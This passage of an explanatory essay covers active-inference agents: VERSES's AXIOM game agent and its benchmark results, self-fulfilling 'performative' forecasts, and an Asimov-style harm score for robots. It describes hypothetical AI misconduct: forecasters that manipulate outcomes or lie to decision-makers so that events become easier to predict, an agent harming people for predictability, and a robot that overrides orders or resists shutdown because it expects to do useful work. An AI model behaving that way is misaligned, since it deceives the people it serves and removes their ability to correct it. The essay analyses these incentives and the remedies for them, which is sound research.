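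The boldest claims come from VERSES, which sells AI software. In a press release, VERSES (2025) said its robotics model "needs no training". It also said of robots' difficulty with new situations, "We have solved this problem of adaptability". The robot needed no offline training, but people tuned its skills by hand. The company also wrote that its models adapt by exploring the environment, but its own researchers list exploration and map-building as future work. They tested the robot only in simulation.

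Mainstream robotics also has commercial promoters and unsolved problems. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), from World Labs, a company that develops world models, describes the gap between a compelling demonstration and reliable operation as a major barrier, and says that each new task or environment can require substantial manual effort. A model that works after a few episodes of tuning would be valuable if it also worked outside the simulator.

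Grasping would be a good next test. In the Habitat experiments, an object within 15 centimetres of the gripper snapped into it, for both the active-inference robot and the learned baselines. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024) rebuilt the same three household tasks with realistic grasping, where success depends heavily on how the object is lying. *GeoHAT* (2026) has since tested a learned policy in that simulator on the picking and placing parts of TidyHouse and PrepareGroceries, after training on 1,000 recorded movements per object. Comparing a hand-written model there with learned skills that are also allowed to retry would show how much of VERSES's lead comes from active inference.

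## AXIOM: a game-playing agent that builds its own model

The household robot's model could not represent a ball hidden in a pot because its designers had left out that possibility. An agent that learned the structure of its own model might depend less on its designers' foresight. VERSES, the company behind that robot, tried this with AXIOM, an agent that adds objects, motions and rules to its model while it plays a video game. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) report in *AXIOM* that the agent learned several simple games within 10,000 steps. It still relied on general assumptions about objects and a reward signal from the game.

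### From pixels to predicted rewards

AXIOM has four modules. Each is a mixture model, which explains data as coming from a set of clusters, or components.

The first module splits the image into objects. It describes each of the 33,600 pixels in a frame by its colour and position, then groups them into at most 32 slots. Each slot is a Gaussian blob with a colour, a position, a width and a height. The agent also tracks each object's velocity and how long it has been out of sight, which makes ten numbers per object.

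The second module gives objects identities by sorting the slots into at most 32 types according to colour and shape. After the agent has watched one bomb fall, it can use what it learned to predict how a similar-looking bomb will fall.

The third module holds a library of up to 500 motions, which all the objects share. Each motion is a linear rule:

next state = D × present state + b

D is a table of weights and b is a constant shift. One rule might describe a ball in free flight and another a paddle moving left. When a ball bounces, it switches to another rule, so its path is piecewise linear.

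The fourth module predicts when objects will switch rules and what reward will follow. It has up to 5,000 components, each describing a kind of situation: the object's type, position and velocity, the type and distance of the nearest object, the agent's action, the next motion and the reward. The module averages the predictions of the components that best match the present situation, giving more weight to closer matches.

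To choose an action, the agent imagines 512 sequences of 32 actions. It scores each by its predicted reward plus 0.1 times the information it expects to gain about the fourth module, then carries out the first action of the best sequence. The agent uses the predicted reward directly, without the bonus for uncertain outcomes that made the food-seeking agent gamble. The paper's formula has the wrong sign for information gain, so it would make the agent avoid information, but the experiments show that the program seeks it.

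### Adding and merging components

When an observation arrives, a module computes how well each existing component explains it. Let ℓ be the expected log-probability density under the best component, and p₀ the density under an empty component that has seen no data. The module assigns the observation to the existing component if

ℓ ≥ ln p₀ + ln α

and otherwise creates a new one, unless it has reached its limit. A small α makes the module reluctant to grow.

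Suppose objects differ only in shade, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an empty component has the same probability density at every shade, so ln p₀ is zero. The agent's model contains one object type, with a mean shade of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Shade of the new object | Score under the known type | Result with α = 0.1 (threshold −2.30) | Result with α = 0.0001 (threshold −9.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
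| 0.3 | 0.88 | Known type | Known type |
| 0.6 | −6.62 | New type | Known type |
| 0.7 | −11.12 | New type | New type |

The designer's choice of α therefore determines whether the object with shade 0.6 counts as a new kind of thing. Heins and colleagues also list a threshold for each module, which they held fixed across all the games in their experiments.

In *Explode*, one of the games, a bomber drops bombs and the player tries to catch them in a bucket. When the first bomb appears, no existing slot explains its pixels well, so the first module opens a new one. The bomb looks unlike the player and the bomber, so the second module adds a new type. As the bomb falls, the third module adds a rule for falling. If the bomb misses the bucket, the fourth module adds a component for a bomb at that spot with a reward of −1. The next bomb reuses the type and the falling rule, but if it lands somewhere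 else, the fourth module may add another component for essentially the same event.

Merging removes this duplication. Every 500 frames, the program searches the fourth module for pairs of similar components. It generates data from the model and merges a pair if the merged component predicts rewards and motions at least as well. A component that covers several landing spots also covers the space between them, so the agent can expect to lose a point for a missed bomb even in places where it has never seen one land.

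Merging also makes these forecasts more confident. The program starts its tally for each possible reward at 1. If the rewards are −1, 0 and +1, a component that has recorded one miss has tallies of 2, 1 and 1, and predicts a penalty with probability 0.5. Merging ten such components counts the starting tallies only once, which gives 11, 1 and 1, and a probability of 0.85.

Only the fourth module merges its components. The program stores no past frames, so it tests merges on data generated by its own model. A merge can therefore preserve the model's mistakes.

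### Ten games in 10,000 steps

VERSES built its own benchmark, Gameworld 10k, with ten games based on arcade classics such as Pong and Breakout. Single-coloured shapes move around the screen, and the player usually gains a point for a success and loses one for a failure. Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement-learning programs. BBF learns the value of actions directly from images, while Google DeepMind's DreamerV3 learns a neural world model and uses it to practise. The table gives the total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged across ten runs.

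| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aviate* | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| *Bounce* | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| *Cross* | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| *Drive* | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| *Explode* | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| *Fruits* | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| *Gold* | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
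| *Hunt* | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| *Impact* | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| *Jump* | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games and tied with the better one in two. The paper's text describes AXIOM as at least on par in every game, but it scored below both rivals in *Cross* and *Drive*. Its largest leads were in *Gold* and *Hunt*, where the player moves freely in two dimensions and merging lets the agent apply what it learns in one place to another. Without merging, it lost about three quarters of its score in each of these two games.

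With ten times as many steps as AXIOM's 10,000, BBF reached AXIOM's score in *Hunt*, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress there. Both improved in *Gold* but stayed below AXIOM's score.

AXIOM is also much smaller. It used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Its advantage in computing time is less clear:

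| Time per step (milliseconds) | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the model | 18 | 135 | 221 |
| Planning | 534 | None | 823 |
| Total | 552 | 135 | 1,044 |

At these speeds, 10,000 steps would take AXIOM 92 minutes, BBF 23 minutes and DreamerV3 almost three hours. The paper instead gives about 30 minutes for both AXIOM and BBF, and two and a half hours for DreamerV3. Simulating 64 action sequences instead of 512 could make AXIOM faster, and in a small test this change made no significant difference to its scores.

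In a press release, VERSES (2025) said that AXIOM "learns 39 times faster" than DreamerV3. The running times in the paper show that it is five times faster. VERSES's white paper *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM 'Digital Brain'* reports that AXIOM became competent after 3,175 steps and DreamerV3 after 24,207, a ratio of 7.6. The product of the two ratios is 38, so the company may have multiplied them to get its figure.

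Soothsayer Analytics (2025), an outside firm whose report VERSES hosts, ran each game ten times and found AXIOM ahead of DreamerV3 in most, with averages close to the paper's. This supports the published scores, but the firm used the same games, so it did not test whether AXIOM works beyond them. In *Mastering Atari Games with Natural Intelligence*, VERSES claims strong results on several real Atari games, but for a different agent, Genius. Heins and colleagues list Atari as future work for AXIOM.

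### Curiosity in traffic

Removing the information-gain term raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games, though the difference was large compared with the variation between runs only in *Cross* and *Drive*. In *Cross*, the player gains a point for crossing eight lanes of traffic and loses one for each collision. Without the information-gain term, the agent had a few collisions and then stopped trying to cross. It did better by staying put, as in the dark room, and its score of −7 was the best in the table.

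The curious agent kept colliding with cars because each collision was informative. Merging made this worse by combining safe moves up the road into one familiar component, which left little to learn from them, while collisions with different cars remained unfamiliar. Without merging, each position on the road had its own component, so the agent had a reason to visit the far side, and its score rose from −68 to −34. Heins and colleagues conclude that merging too early can be harmful, but do not settle when to merge.

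They expect curiosity to matter more in games that are harder to explore. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) gives a similar explanation for another agent: in a simple environment, an agent that learns without seeking information may do just as well at first, because random exploration is enough.

### The assumptions that remain

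AXIOM learns how many objects, types and motions it needs to model a game, but its designers decided what an object, a motion and an interaction could be. Heins and colleagues did not test the games in the third column of the table below, so the last column is an inference from how the modules work.

| Built-in assumption | How AXIOM implements it | A game that would break it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
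| The world consists of objects | Every pixel belongs to one single-coloured blob | A ball with wide stripes | Several slots for one ball |
| Motion is piecewise linear | Up to 500 fixed rules | An object that jitters at random | Ever more rules and poor forecasts |
| Interactions are sparse | Only the nearest object within a set radius counts | A switch that opens a distant door | The door seems to open at random |
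| Rewards define success | The game supplies the points | A game that gives points for the wrong event | The agent pursues that event |

The interaction radius is 0.075 on a screen two units wide, or about six pixels. In the switch example, if the switch was on in half of the agent's visits to the door, the fourth module would predict an open door half the time, whatever the switch's current position. More play would not help, because every component the module adds records the same list of features, which doesn't include the state of a distant switch. AXIOM therefore learns structure in a limited sense, since it can add another object but not a new kind of connection between objects.

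Many other models share the first assumption. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that object-based models assume a scene divides cleanly into separate things, and that they scale poorly when they consider every pair of objects. Thirty-two objects, for example, make 496 pairs. AXIOM avoids this problem by considering only one neighbour per object, so it can miss events that depend on three objects at once.

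Heins and colleagues tested one of AXIOM's assumptions, that objects of the same type look alike. Halfway through each game, they changed either the shapes or the colours of everything on the screen. Changing the shapes caused little trouble, but changing the colours often lowered the score for a while, because the second module created new types and the agent had to relearn how they behaved. In *Explode*, the module classed the recoloured bomber as the player.

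Because the model's variables are readable, the researchers could set the second module to ignore colour when the change came. This prevented the drop in *Explode* but did not help in *Hunt* or *Fruits*, where some helpful and harmful objects have the same shape. The fix also required someone to know what had changed. BBF showed no drop after either change, perhaps because it had not yet learned much. DreamerV3 recovered from the new colours, as AXIOM did.

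Knowledge about a particular game still helped. In one variant, the researchers tuned the interaction radius by hand instead of letting the fourth module learn how distance matters. This raised the average score in nine of the ten games.

### Simple models and models learned from scratch

Merging follows from a general result in Bayesian statistics. Bayesian statisticians usually compare models by their evidence, the probability each model gives to the data after averaging over its unknown parameters. The logarithm of the evidence equals accuracy minus complexity, so an extra component raises the evidence only if it increases accuracy by more than it increases complexity.

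Suppose a bomb has landed five times on the left of the screen and five times on the right, and every landing cost a point. One model has a single component with one unknown probability of a penalty, and the other has a separate component, with its own probability, for each side. If all values of these probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the evidence is 1/11 for the single component and 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 for the two. The simpler model is therefore favoured by about 3.3 to 1, although both could fit the data perfectly. If only the landings on the left had cost a point, the evidence for the single component would fall to 1/2,772 while the evidence for two stayed at 1/36, so separate components would be favoured by 77 to 1.

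Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, distinguish two ways to find a model of the right size. A designer can start with a model that is too large and remove what it does not need, as in neural network pruning. Statisticians call the Bayesian version "model reduction". Or the designer can start with nothing and add a part only when the existing ones cannot explain an observation. Their method grows a model and then reduces it, and they aim to learn the structure and parameters "from, and only from, observations or data".

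They demonstrated the method on a small arcade game. The agent keeps the transitions that form a loop through rewarded states and avoid punished ones. It plans by working backwards from a goal to find the shortest route. Punishments rule out transitions instead of counting as negative rewards, so an agent like this playing *Cross* would not accept a collision in exchange for a point on the far side. The agent can learn a description of the world from observations alone, but someone has to specify which observations count as rewards or punishments before it can learn which states lead to them.

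Learning structure also becomes harder as models grow. With ten variables, there are more than a trillion possible patterns of one-way connections without loops. In *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025) propose fixing most of the architecture and searching over only four properties: how far the model extends in time, how many levels it has, how many separate factors it tracks, and how much it remembers about past motion. They still describe learning structure and parameters together at scale as the core unsolved challenge. They add that current methods track uncertainty about states and parameters but not about structure. AXIOM, for example, assigns a recoloured bomb to either an old type or a new one, without keeping both possibilities open.

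Getting the number of components exactly right may matter less. In *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference*, an agent with five slots for operating conditions did about as well as one with three, the number of conditions that occurred, and its spare slots stayed available for new conditions. The agent in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* instead adds a component when its fit to the data falls below a threshold. It learned repeated tasks faster by reusing components from earlier tasks.

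### Whether general assumptions are easier to get right

One objection is that learning the structure only moves the designer's choices up a level. AXIOM was not given the rules of Pong, but its designers chose what counts as an object, how close objects must be to interact, and how poor a fit justifies adding a component. The paper lists more than 40 numerical settings. Heins and colleagues concede that the core assumptions are "engineered rather than discovered autonomously", and they want future agents to infer them from data.

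The reply is that general assumptions are easier to get right than particular ones. In any game, objects usually persist, move smoothly and affect each other on contact. A designer can check such an assumption on many tasks, whereas a rule about one kitchen drawer is useful only for that drawer. AXIOM's results give this reply some support, because the same settings worked well in several games.

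The support is weaker than it looks because VERSES designed the games to suit the assumptions. VERSES explains that Atari games have quirks that break the rules about objects and physics that such models rely on, so Gameworld 10k replaces those quirks with "designed regularities". A fairer test would use games made by people unaware of AXIOM, or images from a real kitchen. A wrong general assumption can also do more damage than a wrong particular one, since it affects every task the agent attempts.

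Failed predictions can reveal some mistakes in an agent's model of the world, but they do not reveal a mistaken goal in the same way. If the programmer of *Explode* had accidentally awarded a point for every missed bomb, AXIOM could learn to predict those points accurately and move the bucket out of the way.

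## A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

An agent can correct its model of the world by comparing its predictions with what happens. This works less well when a prediction helps cause the outcome it describes, because the outcome may then confirm whichever of several beliefs the agent holds. Researchers call such predictions performative. Inflation forecasts, for example, affect what people buy and so affect inflation.

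### Two accurate forecasts of one bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability of a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 0.5, most customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.30. If it is 0.5 or higher, they panic and the chance is 0.99. Two forecasts, 0.30 and 0.99, are self-consistent, because publishing either one makes the chance of a run equal to the forecast. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

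The table scores four forecasts by their expected log loss, which is the average surprise of the outcome under the published probability.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Forecasts of 0.30 and 0.99 are both calibrated, meaning that over many such banks, runs would happen as often as forecast. But a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one, so an agent that minimises prediction error publishes 0.99 and ruins the bank. Even a forecast of 0.60, which is badly wrong, scores better than the accurate 0.30 because it starts the panic that makes a run almost certain.

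An active-inference agent with a separate preference distribution need not do this. If it has no preference between a run and no run, publishing 0.30 has a risk of 0.08 nats and publishing 0.99 has a risk of 0.64 nats, because uncertainty about the outcome lowers risk. If the designer assigns a run a preference probability of 0.01, the risks rise to 0.78 and 4.50 nats. The problem is worse for agents whose forecasts also serve as their goals, and for agents that come to prefer whatever they have experienced.

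In this example, the forecast with the lowest loss is at least accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is unusual. In the paper's bank-run example, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and the fixed points are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. The forecasts 0.10 and 0.90 both have an expected log loss of 0.33 nats. Publishing 0.97 raises the true chance only to 0.94, so the forecast is exaggerated, but it lowers the loss to 0.25 because it makes a run more likely. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never equals the true probability.

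### Making the world easier to predict

The newspaper's system can influence the bank only by choosing a forecast. An agent that can also act can reduce its prediction error in a second way, by making the world more predictable. It might spread rumours until a run is certain, or persuade the bank to close so that no run can happen. Agents that stay in dark rooms or seek familiar states are also making their world more predictable. In an extreme case, an agent might kill people, since dead people are much more predictable than living ones, as Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

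Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explored these possibilities in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a forecasting system set up to maximise accuracy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises two of the story's worries. The first is that the system's forecasts will shape events, so that stocks rise or fall because it predicted they would. The second is that it will nudge people towards being easier to predict, which reminds the main character of George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever.

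How developers train a real program determines whether it would behave like this. Suppose the newspaper's program starts at 0.20 and adjusts its forecast towards the outcomes it observes. Runs happen at 30 per cent of banks, so it moves to 0.30 and stays there. It never compares its loss with what it would have been at 0.99. A program that starts at 0.70 moves up to 0.99. This training can therefore produce self-fulfilling forecasts, but the starting point, rather than ease of prediction, determines which one the program reaches. Nor does the training teach the program to give a bad forecast today to make tomorrow easier to predict, because it corrects today's error and doesn't reward the program for tomorrow's success.

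This protection disappears if anything selects forecasts or programs by their total loss. A developer who tried both programs and kept the more accurate one would keep the one that causes runs. Hudson lists other ways such selection could happen, including competition between companies and programs that search for the forecast with the best expected score. A program trained only on historical data might also start to exploit its influence once people act on its forecasts.

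A forecaster may not need a detailed model of itself either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that believing in highly accurate predictors could be enough to produce self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if a program has learned that the newspaper's forecasts usually come true, it may treat the forecast it is about to publish as evidence that the predicted event will happen.

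### Choosing an action by choosing a belief

Self-fulfilling beliefs can also be useful. Demski describes a decision theory called FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory, and gives most of the credit for it to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. The agent starts with a function b, which takes any belief p it might hold and gives the probabilities that would result from holding it. It then follows two rules:

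1. The belief must be self-consistent, so b(p) = p.
2. Among the self-consistent beliefs, the agent adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

In the first bank example, the first rule permits forecasts of 0.30 and 0.99 but excludes the false forecast of 0.60. If the agent's utility function counts a run as bad, the second rule selects 0.30. The agent chooses between accurate forecasts by how good their results are, not by how predictable those results are.

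FixDT treats ordinary actions the same way. Suppose a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot believes there is more than a 75 per cent chance that the motor will turn on. Being certain that the motor will run is self-consistent, and so is being certain that it won't. The robot moves by adopting the first belief, so its designer doesn't need to give it a separate list of actions.

Active inference also produces movement from beliefs about movement, but it biases those beliefs towards success. The blocked robot arm, for example, believed it was closer to its goal than it was. FixDT would rule out that belief because holding it did not make it true.

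Some situations have no self-consistent belief. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.90 unless the government rescues the bank, which it does whenever the forecast is 0.5 or higher, cutting the chance to 0.05. Every forecast is then wrong. Demski avoids this by requiring b to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. If the chance fell steeply but continuously as the forecast rose past 0.5, a forecast of about 0.5 would be right.

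The agent's larger problem is learning which beliefs are self-consistent. Suppose it wrongly thinks that publishing any forecast moves the chance of a run halfway from that forecast to 0.99. It expects a forecast of 0.30 to produce a chance of 0.645, so it rules out 0.30 and publishes 0.99. Runs follow 99 per cent of the time, as both its mistaken model and a correct one predict, so it never discovers the mistake. Publishing 0.30 would reveal it, but under the first rule the agent can't publish a forecast it believes to be false.

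Demski thinks agents may be able to learn attractive fixed points, where a forecast close to the fixed point produces a probability even closer to it. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, 0.10 and 0.90 are attractive, while 0.60 is repulsive because a forecast of 0.61 produces a probability slightly above 0.61, so the evidence pushes the forecast further from 0.60. But an attractive fixed point can be a terrible outcome, even when a repulsive one would be good.

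Demski also considers biasing forecasts towards preferred outcomes, as active inference does. A news network might publish forecasts of bank runs 10 per cent below its honest estimates, hoping to calm customers. But viewers could learn to add the 10 per cent back, and the published numbers would no longer be probabilities in the usual sense. A designer could instead build the bias into the robot's motor, but the motor would then need a specification of which outcomes count as success, and with that it might as well make the decision itself.

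### Acting to prove a model right

Jan Kulveit, who co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, thinks people have something like the bad version of this loop. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) gives the example of a person whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who may bring them about because doing so reduces prediction error. In the comments, Kulveit predicted that people would be biased towards actions that "prove their models are right", even when those actions harm them. Kulveit gave a 0.6 probability that active inference is a basic design principle of the mind, compared with 0.95 for predictive processing as an account of perception.

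A critic in the comments offered the simpler explanation that social animals benefit from being seen to be right. The critic suggested testing non-social animals. An experimenter could make an animal think it was doing worse at a task than it was, then correct the feedback. An animal that wanted to minimise prediction error might first return to the position it thought it was in. But an animal that learned it was ahead might also sensibly try less hard, so the result could be hard to interpret.

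The critic also pointed out that some versions of active inference reproduce ordinary reward-seeking exactly, so the theory as a whole does not predict this bias. Kulveit based the case for active inference on its theoretical elegance and what Kulveit called vague introspective evidence, so the bias in people is a testable guess rather than an established finding. An artificial agent can certainly have this bias. The deep-learning agent that settled on "down" chose that action largely because its network predicted the results well.

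### Language models that learn from their own output

In 2023, Kulveit and Rose Hadshar extended the argument to large language models in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kulveit and Hadshar compare this training to perception, since the model adjusts its internal picture of the world to reduce prediction error. The model's output then affects the world, because people publish it, carry out the plans in it and pick up ideas from it.

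For the model to resemble an active-inference agent, the effects of its output must also return to it. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, describe three ways this could happen, from the loosest loop to the tightest:

- Text written by one model ends up in the training data of the next.
- Developers use conversations with a model to fine-tune later versions of it.
- A model learns continuously from its own output and users' responses.

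Kulveit and Hadshar expect tighter feedback loops to make models more aware of themselves and to create a drive to change the world to match their predictions. For example, they imagine a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, so the next round of training reinforces whatever computation produced it. The model doesn't need to intend this. Kulveit and Hadshar were confident that language models act on the world and moderately confident that the loop would close, but they described the consequences as speculative.

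The example supports only part of the claim. The next model learns the explanation because it is now common in the training text, and it would also learn an equally widespread bad one. Ordinary training does not compare this world with one in which the model had written something else, so it does not particularly favor output that makes the world predictable. Favoring such output would require some further selection by total loss, as with the newspaper's program.

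In a 2024 interview, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Daniel Filan raised another objection, that the loop already seems closed because each word a language model produces becomes part of its input for the next. A commenter on *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* made the same point and added that a model can use a question to get a particular answer from a user. Kulveit replied to Filan that this loop exists only while the model is running, and that most of the model's knowledge comes from earlier training, which did not include the results of its own actions.

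Kulveit also offered some evidence of feedback between generations of models. The internet contains many conversations with ChatGPT, so a model trained on internet text might guess that it is ChatGPT, and Kulveit said that models from other companies often do. This shows that one model's output can affect how another describes itself, but not that either model steers the world towards its predictions.

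Closing the loop would not determine what a model tried to bring about. Janus, whose essay *Simulators* inspired the post, commented that animals must have an optimism bias that makes them predict and act out good futures. A language model without this bias would presumably only make the world more predictable. Janus suggested giving models a belief that everything will turn out well by human standards, but acknowledged that this would still require solving the full alignment problem. Filan doubted that fine-tuning could instil such a belief deeply, because people can undo a large model's safety training for less than $100. Kulveit agreed that fine-tuning is shallower than the fixed expectations that shape an animal's learning from birth.

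### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. A developer could hide a random share of the forecasts and score the system only on those, so it would gain nothing by influencing readers. This assumes that the hidden forecasts stay hidden, that there are enough of them to learn from, and that the answer remains useful once people see it. For example, if the chance of a run without any forecast is 0.60, the system will report 0.60, but publishing that number would cause a panic and raise the chance to 0.99.

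Another approach is to change the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, a suitable rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on how sharply outcomes respond to forecasts. Such a rule might require paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. It would still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. No rule can provide this guarantee with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that deter manipulation of two-outcome forecasts, in a model that includes audits.

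A decision-maker can also ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. Suppose a regulator has two plans to save the bank. Plan A would succeed half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the regulator chooses A and the forecaster's expected log loss is 0.69 nats. If it falsely gives A a 20 per cent chance, the regulator chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected loss drops to 0.56. The lie goes undiscovered because the regulator never tries A. Hudson adapts this problem from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this kind of lying with a single forecaster.

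Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters and scores each one relative to the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the regulator towards a predictable plan, because that makes the task easier for everyone. Suppose two forecasters both give A a 20 per cent chance, and the regulator acts on the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one switches to the honest 50 per cent, the regulator chooses A, and the honest forecaster beats the other by an expected 0.22 nats. Hudson proves that only this kind of zero-sum scoring can provide the incentive for honesty without building in preferences over outcomes.

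The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. For example, if someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster could still influence what they order by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, designed so that training could exploit the forecasts' influence on decisions. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose but less accurate about the full set, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that models had already learned. The reduction was fastest when the two competing forecasts came from the same model but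 differed slightly, perhaps because the decision-maker then tried a wider range of actions.

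## Asimov's laws written as a generative model

Zero-sum scoring can remove a forecaster's reason to steer people without giving an agent any reason to help them. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose to build that reason into the agent's preferences. Their example is the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science-fiction collection *I, Robot* (1950). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless this conflicts with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Asimov wrote stories about how the laws fail, and Da Costa and colleagues offer them as an illustration, not a working solution.

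### Harm measured by the person's own model

The robot first needs a model of the person. It treats her as a part of its environment with her own observations, actions and internal states. It uses what she sees and does to infer the generative model that best explains her behaviour, assuming that she minimises expected free energy or some other known objective. Computational psychiatrists already do something similar with patients' choices. The task is easier if the robot can assume that she thinks as it does. Otherwise it has to learn the structure of her model, much as AXIOM learned the objects in a game. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built an agent that can do this.

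In active inference, a person's preferences are part of her generative model, so a robot that has inferred the model can also estimate how well she is doing:

well-being = ln P′(d′)

harm, h = −ln P′(d′)

P′ is the person's generative model and d′ is the data she has at that moment, drawn from her past and present states. Harm is therefore her surprise, in nats, under her own model. In practice, the robot would use the free-energy bound on surprise. An event with a probability of 0.60 under her model does her 0.51 nats of harm, and an event with a probability of 0.05 does her 3.00 nats.

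This definition depends on the claim that people expect what they prefer, which Sun and Firestone disputed. Someone with chronic pain may confidently expect tomorrow to hurt. Under the definition, a painful day is then almost harmless to them, and a sudden recovery is more harmful.

### The First Law as a score

The robot scores each possible course of action, a, by

G(a) = KL( P(h | a, d) ‖ C(h) ) + E[ −ln P(o | h, d) ]

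Here d is the robot's own data so far, and P(h | a, d) is its forecast of the person's harm if it does a. C(h) is its preference distribution over that harm. The first term is the risk, and the second is the ambiguity, where o is what the robot will observe and E averages over the forecast. The robot is more likely to take an action with a lower G. The person's harm is the only outside variable in the score, although the robot needs many others to forecast it. Doing nothing is also an action with a forecast, so the formula covers harm through inaction.

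Da Costa and colleagues suggest a C that falls exponentially as harm rises, or one that sets a threshold. They expect such a robot to be cautious. To minimize risk, it avoids levels of harm that C makes improbable, and to minimize ambiguity, it gathers information when it cannot tell how someone is doing. For example, an assistant might ask clarifying questions before it starts a task.

The caution that risk produces depends on how fast C falls as harm increases. If C is proportional to e^(−h), every nat of expected harm adds 1 to the score. Ignoring a shared constant, a 1 per cent chance of 100 nats then scores 0.94, and a certain harm of 1 nat scores 1.00. The robot would choose the small chance of disaster, because risk contains the same bonus for uncertain outcomes that made the food-seeking agent gamble. A distribution that falls faster, such as half a bell curve, would penalise the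 disaster far more.

With several people, C is a joint distribution over everyone's harm. The simplest version treats people equally and independently. With the exponential C, 10 nats of harm to one person count the same as 1 nat to each of ten people. This version also favours people with rigid expectations. Someone whose model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a refusal suffers 6.91 nats when the robot refuses, while someone whose model assigns 0.2 suffers 1.61. Da Costa and colleagues call the choice of joint distribution a complex ethical and societal question and leave it open.

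The Second and Third Laws are meant to emerge from learning rather than from separate formulas. The other variables are put back into the score with flat preferences, and the robot learns better preferences from experience. Disobedience surprises people, which counts as harm, so the robot should learn to obey. A destroyed robot cannot prevent harm, so it should also learn to protect itself.

The robot then obeys only as long as it calculates that obeying benefits people. Da Costa and colleagues accept that it would override explicit orders for people's benefit, and they want to limit its power to intervene until it understands people's interests better than people do. An order to switch off would be a hard case, because a robot that predicts it will do years of useful work has a reason to refuse.

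### A robot unsure whether to help

Suppose a woman is carrying a heavy box upstairs. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting help and 0.4 to her wanting to manage alone. Her own model assigns probabilities to three outcomes: the robot does what she wants without asking (0.60), it asks and then does what she wants (0.35), or it does the opposite of what she wants (0.05). The corresponding harms, h, are 0.51, 1.05 and 3.00 nats. With C proportional to e^(−h), the robot's preferences for these three levels of harm are the same as her probabilities: 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

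Let o be the robot's final reading of how she feels. If it has not asked, it judges by her face, which it reads correctly 80 per cent of the time, so the ambiguity is 0.50 nats. If it has asked, she tells it plainly, so the ambiguity is zero.

| Action | Expected harm | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help at once | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Leave her alone | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
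| Ask first | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

The robot asks only because of the ambiguity term. If it minimized risk alone, it would take the box at once, even though asking has the lower expected harm. With both terms, it stops asking once its belief that she wants help exceeds about 0.76, which is close to the 0.78 above which helping at once has the lower expected harm.

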